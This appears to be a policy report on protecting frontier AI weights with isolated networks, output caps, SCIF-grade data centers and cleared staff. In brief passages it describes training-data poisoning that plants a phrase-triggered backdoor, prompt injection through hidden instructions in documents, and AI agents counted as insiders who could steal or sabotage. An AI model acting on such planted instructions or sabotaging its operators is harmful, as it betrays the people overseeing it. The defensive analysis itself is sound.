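Thiergart and colleagues treat training data as another supply that an enemy can contaminate. Someone might plant text on the web that teaches a model to misbehave when it later sees a certain phrase. Companies would hold all outside data in a separate area until it passed automated screening, and people would review at least a sample of what the screening flagged. But nobody can reliably detect such text when a skilled attacker has hidden it. The draft requires companies to invest in detection research, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this research needs breakthroughs. Until those come, a company could still train a sabotaged model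 on a perfectly isolated network by bringing in contaminated data.

### How long it would take to steal a model

Isolation is never complete, because people outside the enclave need the model's answers. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to limit how much data can leave each enclave, even if an attacker has beaten every other defense undetected. The limit relies on weights being far larger than the text a model normally produces.

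Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights stored at one byte each, or 2 terabytes in total. Copying it over a link capped at 1 megabyte per second would take about 23 days. A vigilant security team might notice the transfer in that time, although spies often remain inside a network for years.

A thief might not need the full 2 terabytes. RAND warned that models still work decently when each weight is cut to four bits, which would shrink this one to 1 terabyte. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a quarter of the weights, or 250 gigabytes at four bits each, might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. The report advises companies to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its size in memory.

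Its own suggested caps are much stricter than 1 megabyte a second. At SL4, the network connections together could be limited to, for example, 5 percent of the weights' size per year. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes could leave a completely isolated network each month by any route, including drives and paper. The table applies each cap to the same hypothetical model.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full model (2 terabytes) | Four-bit copy (1 terabyte) | Quarter of the four-bit copy |
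|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second (illustrative) | 23 days | 12 days | 3 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5) | 40 months | 20 months | 5 months |
| 5 percent of the model a year (SL4) | 20 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |

Oddly, the SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit for a model of this size. Since SL5 includes the SL4 measures, SL4's 5 percent rule would presumably still apply to the network links. SL5's monthly cap is tighter only for models above 12 terabytes. RAND said that setting the threshold needed more research, and Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a number.

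The strict caps also restrict honest users. At four or five bytes per token, a link of 1 megabyte a second can carry more than 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of plain text each second, which is plenty for a research staff. The 5 percent rule allows an average of about 3 kilobytes, or roughly 700 tokens, a second. A company running thousands of AI agents around the clock would soon use up that allowance. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, summarizing results inside the enclave, or sending out only an experiment plan for a weaker model outside to carry out. The experts who spoke to RAND disagreed heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them both ineffective and crippling.

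A cap protects small models less well and doesn't protect ideas at all. If developers learn to pack the same abilities into a few gigabytes, the weights will no longer be much larger than ordinary output. A two-sentence insight that saves a competitor months of work would get through any of these limits in a fraction of a second.

### Why the cap may confine training to one site

Developers sometimes want to spread a training run over several data centers, because one site can't supply enough power or chips. To keep their copies of the model synchronized, each site calculates how the weights should change after each batch of data and shares the result with the others. These adjustments, called gradients, contain a number for each weight, so a full set is about as large as the model.

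With the illustrative model and a cap of 1 megabyte a second, a single gradient exchange between sites would take 23 days, whereas training systems commonly exchange gradients every few seconds. Even exchanging them once a day would require a link of about 23 megabytes a second, which a thief could use to take the whole model in a day. Compressing the gradients would help somewhat, but thieves can compress weights too, so any link fast enough for this kind of training would still be fast enough to steal the model.

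Thiergart and colleagues would allow larger transfers on encrypted drives. They give the speculative example of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which sites exchange gradients once a day by courier. They acknowledge that distributed training may be infeasible under their rule. The rule might change if engineers could show that long-distance links are safe against the most capable states, since a fast link between two enclaves would then carry the weights only from one protected place to another. One of the draft's main open questions is whether several encryption devices in a row can provide that assurance. For now, a company that wants SL5 would have to fit its largest training runs into one facility or find a training method that needs much less communication.

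### Classified methods for unclassified work

Most of these requirements come from how the government protects its secrets. RAND asks for protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret compartmented information, but doesn't require the government to accredit the site. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the SCIF rules in their draft largely by substitution, replacing references to classified information with "SL5-protected information". The company's own screening replaces the security clearance, and its chief security officer or site manager certifies the building. The company also decides which of its models need this protection.

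Because these requirements don't make any information classified, no official has to determine that each researcher has a governmental reason to see a file, and no law bars the company from employing foreign nationals on the work, although the draft does not specify how to screen them to an equivalent standard. A company could also start immediately, without waiting for Congress or a contract.

But a company can copy the government's procedures more easily than its powers. Private investigators can use only records the law lets them see, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against the attacker they describe. As possible remedies, they raise classified contracts, information sharing with agencies and new legislation. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. Only the government and its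 contractors can use the National Security Agency's highest grade of encryption device and the Pentagon's trusted chip factories.

Self-certification is also weak, because a security manager who refuses to certify a building may be holding up a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars that his own employers want to start. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of private certification among their open questions. An outside inspector with no stake in the schedule could address much of this problem without having to classify anything.

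### How close companies are

Neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues grade individual companies, so any estimate of a company's security level has to be based on what each level requires. Many of the experts interviewed in 2024 understood that organizations already had many of the measures in place, especially at the lower levels. SL3 is harder to meet because developers would have to replace common research tools and limit the number of people who can copy the weights to 20.

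RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't provide the isolation SL4 requires, though a more specialized service might. SL4 also requires confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while a chip is processing it. In mid-2024 this wasn't ready for routine use on AI chips. A company that serves its best model from ordinary cloud data centers is therefore probably below SL4 for that model, however secure its research offices are.

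No company could have met the draft SL5 standard when it came out in March 2026, because the standard was incomplete and the available chips fell short of it. The problem was still unsolved in July, when *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, described protecting weights from the strongest adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security. The agenda proposes new hardware to protect them, partly for highly sensitive national security settings where the protected areas in today's chips would not be enough. This hardware is close to the sealed hardware RAND wanted two years earlier.

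## Can AI research be done on isolated networks?

Even with suitable chips, researchers in an isolated facility would have to work without the internet, which supplies most of their software and much of their data. The US nuclear weapons laboratories run some of the world's fastest computers on classified networks, so large-scale computing is possible on an isolated network. But the laboratories' programs change more slowly than an AI company's, and they can plan further ahead for what they need from outside.

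### What a researcher gets from outside

A researcher at an AI company might set up an experiment with PyTorch, an open-source library for building and training neural networks. PyTorch's developers release new versions several times a year, and she needs other software too. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists common examples, such as Megatron Core and DeepSpeed, which help train very large models. These libraries rely on the chipmaker's drivers and compilers, whose versions have to be compatible with theirs. To install a library, she types one command. A package manager then downloads it from a public repository, along with everything it depends on, often dozens of packages by people she has never heard of.

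On Tuesday an AI researcher reads a new paper and runs the code released with it to see whether the method works on her problem. On Wednesday her program crashes after a driver update, and she finds a fix on a public forum. If she hadn't, her company would have asked the chipmaker's engineers. All week a coding assistant on a distant server writes part of her code. On Thursday her colleagues add newly collected web text to the training data. On Friday she trains a model to use websites, which may mean letting it load real pages thousands of times.

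A company could copy most of this into an isolated network. Papers take up little space, and even training text is manageable. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At four bytes per token, that is about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large drives. The coding assistant could run on machines inside the network.

Training a model to use live websites is harder, because an isolated network can't reach them. Engineers would have to build imitation sites, which go out of date and may teach the model habits that fail on real ones. Guo and Tomlinson observe that training and AI services often rely on real-time data from outside, which nobody can stockpile.

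AI software was also developed with internet access. Red Hat Research Quarterly explains that commercial cloud computing, not supercomputing, drove the development of open-source AI software. Some of these programs download a model or dataset the first time they run, so engineers on an isolated network have to find each download and replace it with a local copy.

### How software enters a classified network

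Someone has to approve a new library before it can enter a classified network. Then a machine with an internet connection collects the library and all its dependencies, because a package manager inside the network can't fetch a missing one. A developer's account, *What Air-Gapped Systems Taught Me About Software Supply-Chain Trust*, describes how his team used a single connected machine to gather source code, packages and documentation, then moved everything inside. *Tutorial setup*, from the documentation for the supercomputer package manager Spack, explains how to automate part of this with a mirror, a local copy of the source code that Spack checks on an isolated cluster before it tries the internet.

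The package then goes through security checks. In an article for Intelligence Community News, the software security vendor Sonatype describes a malware scan, a check of each file's type and origin, and sometimes a rule that two people must take part. Staff then carry the package across on tape or a drive, or send it through a one-way link, hardware that can pass data in but not out. They install it, test whether it works with everything else, and start again if something is missing.

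Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, which designs nuclear weapons, does much of this automatically. When a researcher on its unclassified network installs a package, a shared server keeps a copy. LLNL says it copies everything on that server to the classified network about every weekday morning. A package requested on Tuesday should therefore be available there on Wednesday. Other files go through a transfer service, and LLNL publishes its typical transfer times. The table shows these times and how long two larger installations took.

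| What moves | How | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files into Livermore's classified network | One-way link | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Very large transfers in | Tape that staff carry across | Usually within 4 hours |
| Software packages in | Copy of a shared server | Next weekday morning |
| Text files out | Review by a classification specialist, then tape | 1 to 2 hours after the review |
| Livermore's language model service | Separate installation on the classified network | 7 months after the unclassified version |
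| OpenAI's o3 model at Los Alamos | Installation on the Venado supercomputer | 7 months after the agreement |

The language model service started on the unclassified networks in September 2024 and on the classified one in April 2025, according to LLNL (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported OpenAI's agreement with Los Alamos on January 30, 2025, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that o3 was running. Isolation can't explain all of the seven months between the reported agreement and the announcement, because Los Alamos also moved Venado itself to a classified network that year.

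Later upgrades can be faster. When Livermore adopted a newer version of Meta's Llama, it announced the upgrade for its classified network and one unclassified network together, and the classified network got the better chips. But when Livermore later let users choose among several models, it announced this only for the unclassified networks.

Routine software imports need not take much more than a day. Livermore's mirror is this fast because it automatically copies whatever users have requested. If a company wanted a specialist to examine every package first, researchers could wait weeks. A shared repository of pre-approved software would be a compromise. In June 2025, the cybersecurity firm ShorePoint (2025) told the people who secure federal supercomputers that such a repository would be "incredibly valuable", and was still asking how to build one.

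A mirror can also reveal what researchers are interested in, since their requests start on the unclassified network, where a spy might see them. A company could avoid this by copying popular repositories in bulk, whether or not it needs everything in them. It would still depend on the suppliers' terms. Gonsiorowski (2026), in *LC User Meeting*, told Livermore's users that the laboratory's license for the Anaconda collection of Python software expires in 2027 and that it will start blocking Anaconda's paid channels that February. Users can switch to alternatives, but someone has to check that their programs still work.

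Getting information out is much slower than getting it in. To send information out, Livermore's staff need permission from a division or department head, renewed every year, and a specialist reviews every transfer for secrets. Ordinary transfers can contain only text, while images and films go through a special process. An AI researcher would have to go through all of this before sending a strange training curve to an outside expert for an opinion.

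### Attacks that come in with the software

Isolation stops outsiders from logging in, but researchers can still carry an attacker's code inside. Guo and Tomlinson cite a case from December 2022, when an attacker published a malicious package called torchtriton that was automatically installed for some people along with a test version of PyTorch. It collected files from their machines and tried to send them out. A mirror like Livermore's could have copied the package into a classified network the next morning. The package couldn't have sent files back through a one-way link, but a program written for sabotage could do damage without sending anything out.

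PyTorch's maintainers discovered the malicious torchtriton package within days, so a rule against importing anything less than two weeks old would have kept it out, with little disruption to most experiments. Security fixes would need an exception, and a patient attacker could plant code that nobody notices for much longer.

Inspection doesn't solve this either. Sonatype, which sells software analysis products, points out that the usual checks establish where a file came from and that it contains no known malware, but not what the software is made of. In *The National Need for Software Understanding*, Ghormley, Amon and colleagues (2025) at Sandia, another nuclear weapons laboratory, write that agencies should ideally analyze what software might do before they use it, but that the tools to do this don't exist. Most of the specialists at a workshop they describe thought a coordinated national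 effort could make such tools 10 to 100 times better, or more. A company that isolated its research today would have to trust a great deal of code it didn't understand, much as it does now.

AI models need similar checks. LLNL advises staff to treat downloading a model like installing software, because files in some common formats for weights can run hidden code when opened. Staff also have to consider which country a model comes from and what its developer trained it on. The Department of Energy bans the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from its equipment, and a permitted model may have been trained on a banned one's output. A similar ban would hamper an AI company more than it hampers a weapons laboratory, because AI researchers learn a lot by studying how their competitors' published models work.

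Documents can also be dangerous when AI agents read them. LLNL warns of "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions to a model in a text. For example, a research paper could contain a hidden instruction to change an experiment's settings. LLNL recommends accepting documents only from listed sources and giving the system's own rules priority over anything in a document. These precautions make attacks harder, but a model may still follow a hidden instruction.

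### Repairs without the manufacturer

Large training runs are interrupted often. In the best-known published figures, which are now dated, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. It attributed around 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in today's AI data centers fails "daily, sometimes hourly".

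Most of these failures don't require the manufacturer's help. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, because software restarted the run after the other interruptions. That software works just as well on an isolated network. Technicians still have to replace broken parts, but a company can train and vet its own.

Isolation causes more trouble when a fault is new and only the manufacturer's engineers understand it. They would normally log in remotely or ask for complete error logs. Without clearance, they can't log in, and the company has to remove anything secret from the logs before sending them. An engineer who visits needs an escort and may see only a machine that staff have cleared of secret data. Each exchange can take a day, while thousands of expensive chips may sit idle.

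Livermore reduces this problem by giving the manufacturer access to a machine before it holds classified data. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built the laboratory's largest supercomputer, El Capitan, and HPE staff installed it in the spring of 2024. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports that the first users worked on it over an unclassified network, that the laboratory formally accepted it in October 2024, and that it moved to the classified network in March 2025. HPE therefore had about a year to find faults before classified restrictions applied.

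Livermore also has smaller unclassified machines of the same design. If a program crashes on El Capitan, staff can try to reproduce the crash on one of these and show it to the manufacturer. This helps because some of the system software is pre-release, according to LLNL's *Using El Capitan Systems*. But some faults in AI training appear only when tens of thousands of chips work together, so a smaller machine won't reproduce them.

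Failed parts are another problem, because manufacturers like to get them back to settle warranty claims and find out what went wrong. They would want to study, for example, the chips Guo and Tomlinson describe, which pass the factory's tests and then occasionally calculate wrong answers without warning. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but drives and some smaller components keep theirs, so returning them could expose classified data.

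One remedy is "crypto-shredding", in which a drive encrypts everything it stores and staff destroy the key when they retire the drive. *HPC STX Outbrief* (Lee, 2025) lists standard procedures for crypto-shredding among the measures that federal supercomputer centers are putting in place. A security officer may still refuse to let the drive leave the building. The company would then have to destroy it and buy another, and the manufacturer would learn less about why its products fail. This would raise costs but wouldn't stop the research.

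### What the classified supercomputers show

The supercomputer El Capitan is the best evidence that a large isolated system can run modern software. According to *El Capitan*, an online profile of the machine, in November 2025 it drew up to 34.8 megawatts and had 45,056 accelerators, nearly three times as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3. However, Guo and Tomlinson write that the newest AI data centers are much larger than even the fastest supercomputers.

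El Capitan relies on outside software much as an AI company does. Its operating system is derived from a version of Linux, and HPE and the chipmaker AMD supply the compilers and drivers. LLNL describes difficulty getting the two companies' software to work together and with the laboratory's own. Users can also train neural networks on the machine. In the fall of 2025, Gonsiorowski (2025), in *LC User Meeting*, announced versions of PyTorch that the laboratory had optimized for El Capitan and its unclassified relatives.

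But Livermore uses its machines mainly to simulate physical processes, including how nuclear weapons age and perform, with programs that its scientists maintain for years. When Livermore opened a new cluster called Lynx in 2026, one of the laboratory's strategists said that conventional computing would be its "bread and butter", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026). The laboratory was still working out how to fit AI into its work.

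Weapons simulations and AI also need different chips. Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* reports that weapons simulations need very precise arithmetic, which benefits AI much less. As chipmakers design more for AI, Sandia worries about finding suitable hardware. An isolated AI company wouldn't have that problem, because it would want the same chips as everyone else.

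The more important difference for an AI company is that its work changes more often. A weapons scientist may run a familiar program many times with different inputs, so waiting a day for a new library hardly matters. An AI researcher may change the program itself several times a day and want to try a method published that morning. Los Alamos's use of o3 is also limited evidence that AI can be developed on an isolated network, because OpenAI had already trained the model elsewhere. Running a finished model requires a fairly stable set of software, while developing one involves trying many things that don't work.

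Los Alamos expects two new supercomputers, Mission in 2027 and Vision in 2028. Bennet writes in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2026) that their hardware can handle both simulation and AI agents. If the laboratory uses either for AI research on a classified network, its experience will be more relevant evidence than El Capitan's.

### An open network beside the closed one

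A company wouldn't have to isolate everything. Livermore keeps an unclassified companion to El Capitan called Tuolumne, which Livermore Vine's *The fastest in the world* (2025) describes as a machine for open science. An AI company could similarly give each researcher one computer with internet access and another on the isolated network. On the first, she could read papers, try out published code and collect web data. She could also let an older model practice on live websites and send recordings of its attempts through the one-way link.

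Splitting research between an isolated network and an open one works well if the company mainly wants to protect the weights of its best models. It can keep those weights on the isolated network and let people experiment with small models on the open one, where they keep most of their usual freedom. The split works badly for protecting methods, because researchers usually discover them in small experiments. The company would have to move those experiments to the isolated network too, leaving mostly other people's work on the open one.

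Research also goes back and forth between small and large models. When a large run behaves unexpectedly, someone designs a small experiment to find out why. If the large run is on the closed network and the small one is on the open network, the question itself has to pass a review like Livermore's. Researchers would probably avoid the delay by running more small experiments on the closed network, even when nothing about them was secret.

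### AI models inside the gap

AI models could replace some of what researchers lose. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) reports that Livermore's staff can use a commercial AI service for unclassified work. The laboratory also runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on all its networks, including the classified one. Users there can connect these models to their programming tools.

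A frontier AI developer would be better off than Livermore, because it could run its own best model inside the isolated network. The model could write a substitute for a small library instead of having staff import it, or reconstruct a method from a paper whose code hadn't arrived yet. It could also diagnose a crash from logs too sensitive to show the manufacturer. The model would help most with small, well-defined jobs. Replacing PyTorch or the drivers, which thousands of engineers elsewhere keep improving, would be much harder, and the model couldn't easily repair a chip's internal software, which the manufacturer keeps secret.

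AI models can also increase the number of imports into an isolated network. Sonatype notes that coding assistants now choose some of the open-source packages that are brought in, and someone has to check each one. A company could tell its model to use only packages already on the network, but the model might then write a worse version of one that exists outside it.

Code that a model writes inside the network doesn't come from an unknown outsider, but it isn't necessarily safe. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents among the "insiders" who could steal or sabotage, so a second person or a separate model should review what they write. In a weight enclave, where only approved code can run, each repair would also have to pass its tests and be signed. Even if a model wrote the repair in a minute, the training run would stay down until the company finished checking it.

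## Can the largest data centers be built and run to classified standards?

El Capitan is small compared with the sites where companies now train AI. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, lists the biggest as Anthropic and Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment as of November. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch ranked first in September, has about 946 megawatts. El Capitan drew 29.69 megawatts in the speed test for the latest list of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, and up to 34.8 at its peak. New Carlisle therefore has 30 to 35 times El Capitan's power.

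Epoch AI estimates that its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. Even if New Carlisle is smaller by that factor, it has more than 20 times El Capitan's power. Intelligence agencies may have larger secret machines, but they would find it hard to hide one the size of New Carlisle. Epoch sizes data centers from satellite images, permits and the cooling equipment on their roofs and grounds, and foreign governments can do the same. Classification could hide what a campus was used to train, but probably not its existence or approximate computing capacity.

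| Site | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Livermore | 30 to 35 MW | On a classified network since March 2025 |
| National Security Agency, Utah | 65 MW by design | Complete since 2014 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | About 1,037 MW | Operating, with about 1,925 MW planned for 2028 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | About 2,263 MW | Planned for 2028 |

The difference in spending is even larger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year. El Capitan cost $600 million, according to Live Science, so the companies' spending in that quarter would have been enough to buy 350 of them.

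### What the rules ask of a building

The specifications that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes for building SCIFs mostly suit rooms and office suites. The builder needs an approved security plan before work starts, and a site security manager controls who and what comes in. In the United States, ordinary construction workers don't need clearances, though they normally have to be citizens or permanent residents. This makes a large campus much more feasible, because it employs thousands of workers at the peak of construction. The manager would still have to check their identities and inspect deliveries from trucks that arrive all day.

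The finished SCIF needs solid walls, floor and ceiling, few doors, electronic locks, and alarms that guards can answer within minutes. Most openings larger than 96 square inches, or about ten inches square, need bars to stop people climbing through. An office has only a few air ducts that big, but an air-cooled data center may have whole walls of vents. The newest AI machines use liquid cooling, which replaces many of the vents with pipes. But every pipe and cable that passes through a radio-shielded wall needs special treatment, because metal can carry signals out.

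Shielding isn't always necessary. A specialist considers how far the equipment's emissions travel and how close a stranger could get, so a remote campus with wide, guarded grounds may need less shielding than a downtown office. The SL5 draft is stricter and calls for shielding around the racks themselves, wherever the campus is.

Cables that carry unencrypted secrets out of a SCIF must run through protected conduit, which staff inspect for tampering, but cables that stay inside don't need it. Because the chips in a training cluster exchange data over an enormous number of links, this rule favors one large hall over many separate rooms.

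A government official must accredit a SCIF before any secret information enters and approve significant changes later. AI companies fill their campuses one building at a time and replace the chips every few years, so on a large campus some hall would nearly always be waiting for approval. The government could reduce the delay by approving a standard hall once and then checking that each copy matches it. That would suit hyperscalers, which already repeat their designs.

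### What it would cost

The National Security Agency's Utah Data Center is the most useful precedent with a public price. It has about a million square feet of floor space, only a tenth of which is for computers, and cost roughly $1.5 billion, excluding most of its equipment. That is $1,500 per square foot, or $23 million per megawatt.

These two figures give very different estimates for an AI campus. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was planned at about 4 million square feet and 1.2 gigawatts. Its buildings would cost $6 billion at Utah's price per square foot, but $28 billion at Utah's price per megawatt. The price per square foot is the better guide to the cost of security, because spending on walls, doors and alarms depends on floor area, while most of the cost per megawatt is for power and cooling equipment that any data center needs. Even the $6 billion includes much that an ordinary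 building would also have.

For comparison, Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for the US government. Six billion dollars is about an eighth of that. Inflation since the Utah facility was built would raise the figure, and shielding every rack could raise it considerably, though nobody has published a price for doing that on a whole campus. But the chips are so expensive that a company could spend a lot on secure buildings without changing the total very much.

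Time is a bigger problem. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The Utah data center took more than three years, though it is a sixteenth of New Carlisle's size. Electrical faults kept destroying equipment and delayed its opening by about a year, so security wasn't the only reason it took so long. A commercial builder with a tested design might be faster.

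Even a modest delay would matter, because the computing capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI. If security rules delayed what would have been the largest campus by a year, it would open with less than a third of the capacity of the largest site at that time. A government that put its best researchers there would give them less computing power than their competitors had, unless it slowed everyone else down too.

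### Refit or start again

The companies have already designed the buildings where they will probably train the largest models of 2028. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus and the others on Epoch AI's list of the largest planned sites are under construction. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later, and that some can't be added later at all. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security for the report, also thinks that the data centers now being built are not on track to be secure against advanced states.

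Refitting a working campus would also mean shutting parts of it down. At Amazon's price, a gigawatt costs about $38 billion. If a company had to earn that back in five years, closing the site for six months would waste almost $4 billion, perhaps more than the refitting work itself would cost. A company could instead refit one hall at a time, or secure only the unfinished buildings.

The US embassy in Moscow shows how badly a refit can go. When construction began in 1979, the United States let Soviet workers cast concrete parts off site with no Americans watching. Inspectors later found listening devices inside the structure, and work stopped in 1985. The shell stood unused for over a decade. American workers with security clearances eventually replaced the top two floors with four secure ones, and the building opened in 2000.

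A data center in Indiana is much easier to secure, since no hostile government supplies the workers. But builders in a hurry now buy power and cooling equipment in large modules assembled in factories elsewhere. They don't watch the assembly, just as the Americans didn't watch the concrete being made, and they can't take every module apart when it arrives.

A new site on federal land would avoid some of these problems. In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina, which have long done secret nuclear work. Such sites have guards and large grounds, but they don't necessarily have a spare gigawatt of electricity, and power is the main limit on data center construction in general. An estimated 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May, according to *Securing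 the Stack* (2026), a report from the American Security Project, a national security think tank. A company that leased federal land would also still have to build to SCIF specifications and find an agency willing to sponsor the accreditation.

### Parts from abroad

American technology companies regularly buy circuit boards, optical transceivers (which turn electrical signals into light for fiber cables) and liquid cooling parts from China, as the American Security Project documents. The controllers for power, cooling and fire suppression come from a few vendors whose suppliers are hard to trace. Guo and Tomlinson write that the rush for AI hardware has left the supply chain concentrated and poorly secured.

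Classified standards don't require chips made in the United States. El Capitan's processors are made in Taiwan, as are most of the chips in commercial AI data centers. The government accepts this because it can choose suppliers carefully, inspect what arrives and isolate the finished machine. Isolation protects against a device hidden in the hardware much as it does against malicious software, although a device might also leak signals through the power lines.

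However, checking parts is easier for El Capitan than for New Carlisle. A laboratory can examine a fair share of El Capitan's 45,000 accelerators, but a campus with hundreds of thousands, plus the boards and transceivers that connect them, has to rely on samples. Those could easily miss the very few parts a competent spy would tamper with. IAPS recommends that governments find out which components come from China and move their production to more trusted countries. That seems right, but new factories take years to build, and until they open, a rule against Chinese parts would leave builders competing for what other suppliers could make.

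### Landlords and other tenants

A developer may rent its data center from a competitor. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in clouds that serve many customers: the customer wants to protect its data, the developer wants to protect its weights, and the operator wants to protect its machines from both. One customer may find remnants of another's data in a chip's memory, or disrupt another customer by manipulating power and heat.

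A developer can avoid most of this by renting a whole building, but the operator's staff may still control the machines through their management controllers. These are separate computers on each server's main board that let technicians restart the server, update its low-level software and monitor its temperature independently of the main system. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (2026), warns that an attacker who gets into this management layer could spread across a whole cluster. In a classified building, technicians who used the controllers would therefore need clearances even if they never logged in to the servers.

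No federal rule currently requires clearances or even background checks for people with access to AI data centers, according to the American Security Project. Private operators can impose their own requirements, and those that host federal systems in the cloud must. People outside the site can also stop a training run. Chinese hackers spent ten months inside a small public utility in Massachusetts that supplies electricity and water. An attack on such a utility wouldn't reveal any model weights, but it could shut down even a perfectly secured data center.

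### The missing standard

A company building a campus to withstand attacks by states would have no official standard to follow today. Guo and Tomlinson's draft for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose comment period closed in September, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and staff to separate work. Those make up most of what SCIF rules cover. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data center standards for military and intelligence use, but eleven months later nobody had produced them, according to American Security Project.

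SCIF rules alone wouldn't fill the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used commercial standards with the needs of a data center that has one owner and one tenant and trains frontier models. It found that the standards mainly address monitoring traffic going in and out, while a training cluster's heaviest traffic runs between its own chips, too fast for ordinary inspection tools. The standards also do too little to protect the checkpoints that engineers save during training. A SCIF wouldn't solve the problem of internal traffic either, because its walls keep strangers out but can't detect malicious code moving between chips.

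The Foundation suggests adapting NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems instead of writing a new standard. IAPS would introduce a standard in phases, starting with current best practice. Either approach would soon give builders requirements to work from, though probably not in time for the campuses that open in 2028.

### Classified clouds

Commercial companies already run classified data centers, which is the best reason to think that larger ones are possible. Amazon opened an air-gapped cloud for Top Secret work in 2014 and one for Secret work in 2017. heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* reports that both are physically separate from its commercial cloud. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, announced a cloud for Secret nuclear weapons data that it had set up with Amazon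 (NNSA, 2026). The following month, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, would run its cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers with the defense contractor Leidos.

Cleared contractors can now run their own classified projects in Amazon's Secret cloud without building anything themselves, according to MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives*. Northrop Grumman was the first to use the service. An AI developer with a facility clearance and a classified contract could presumably do the same, if Amazon had enough chips there.

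Amazon probably doesn't yet run a classified data center as large as New Carlisle. It hasn't published the size of its existing classified clouds, and construction on the planned 1.3 gigawatts of government capacity was due to begin only in 2026. Some of that capacity is for GovCloud, which handles sensitive but unclassified work, and Amazon hasn't said how much. If it divided the total evenly among its six government regions, each would get a little over 200 megawatts, about a fifth of New Carlisle.

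Amazon's plans with Nvidia suggest a similar size. The two companies intend to install 100,000 Nvidia chips for government work at the Secret level and above, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*. The chips would draw about 200 megawatts, or six times El Capitan's power, assuming roughly 2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. That would be enough to train a respectable model if the chips were all in one place. Amazon is also adding 2 million Nvidia chips across its global network in 2027 and 2028, twenty times the number planned for this government work.

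Agencies mostly want these clouds to run finished models and analyze their own data, which they can do at several smaller sites. A frontier developer would need a single site several times larger, especially under the SL5 draft, which confines each weight enclave to one facility. Amazon's project should at least show how long the government takes to accredit a hall full of AI chips and whether the company can replace those chips on schedule afterwards.

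## Can enough AI researchers be cleared?

A company that moved its research into a classified facility would have to get clearances for nearly everyone who worked there. The process takes months, which a company could plan for. The bigger difficulty is that many AI researchers aren't American citizens and may not become eligible for years.

### How many researchers are foreign

The leading AI developers' shares of foreign nationals on staff aren't public, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, but the companies have recruited heavily from researchers born or educated abroad. The article cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The share without US citizenship must be lower, because the 70 percent includes naturalized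 immigrants and Americans who studied abroad. The estimate is also three years old and covers leading researchers in general, who may differ from the staff of a few companies.

The best-known figures on China come from the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38 percent of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and companies that keep their methods secret don't publish much, so conference papers may not represent their staff well. Just Security also cites MacroPolo for the claim that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. That figure probably describes a narrower group, given the size of China's own AI industry.

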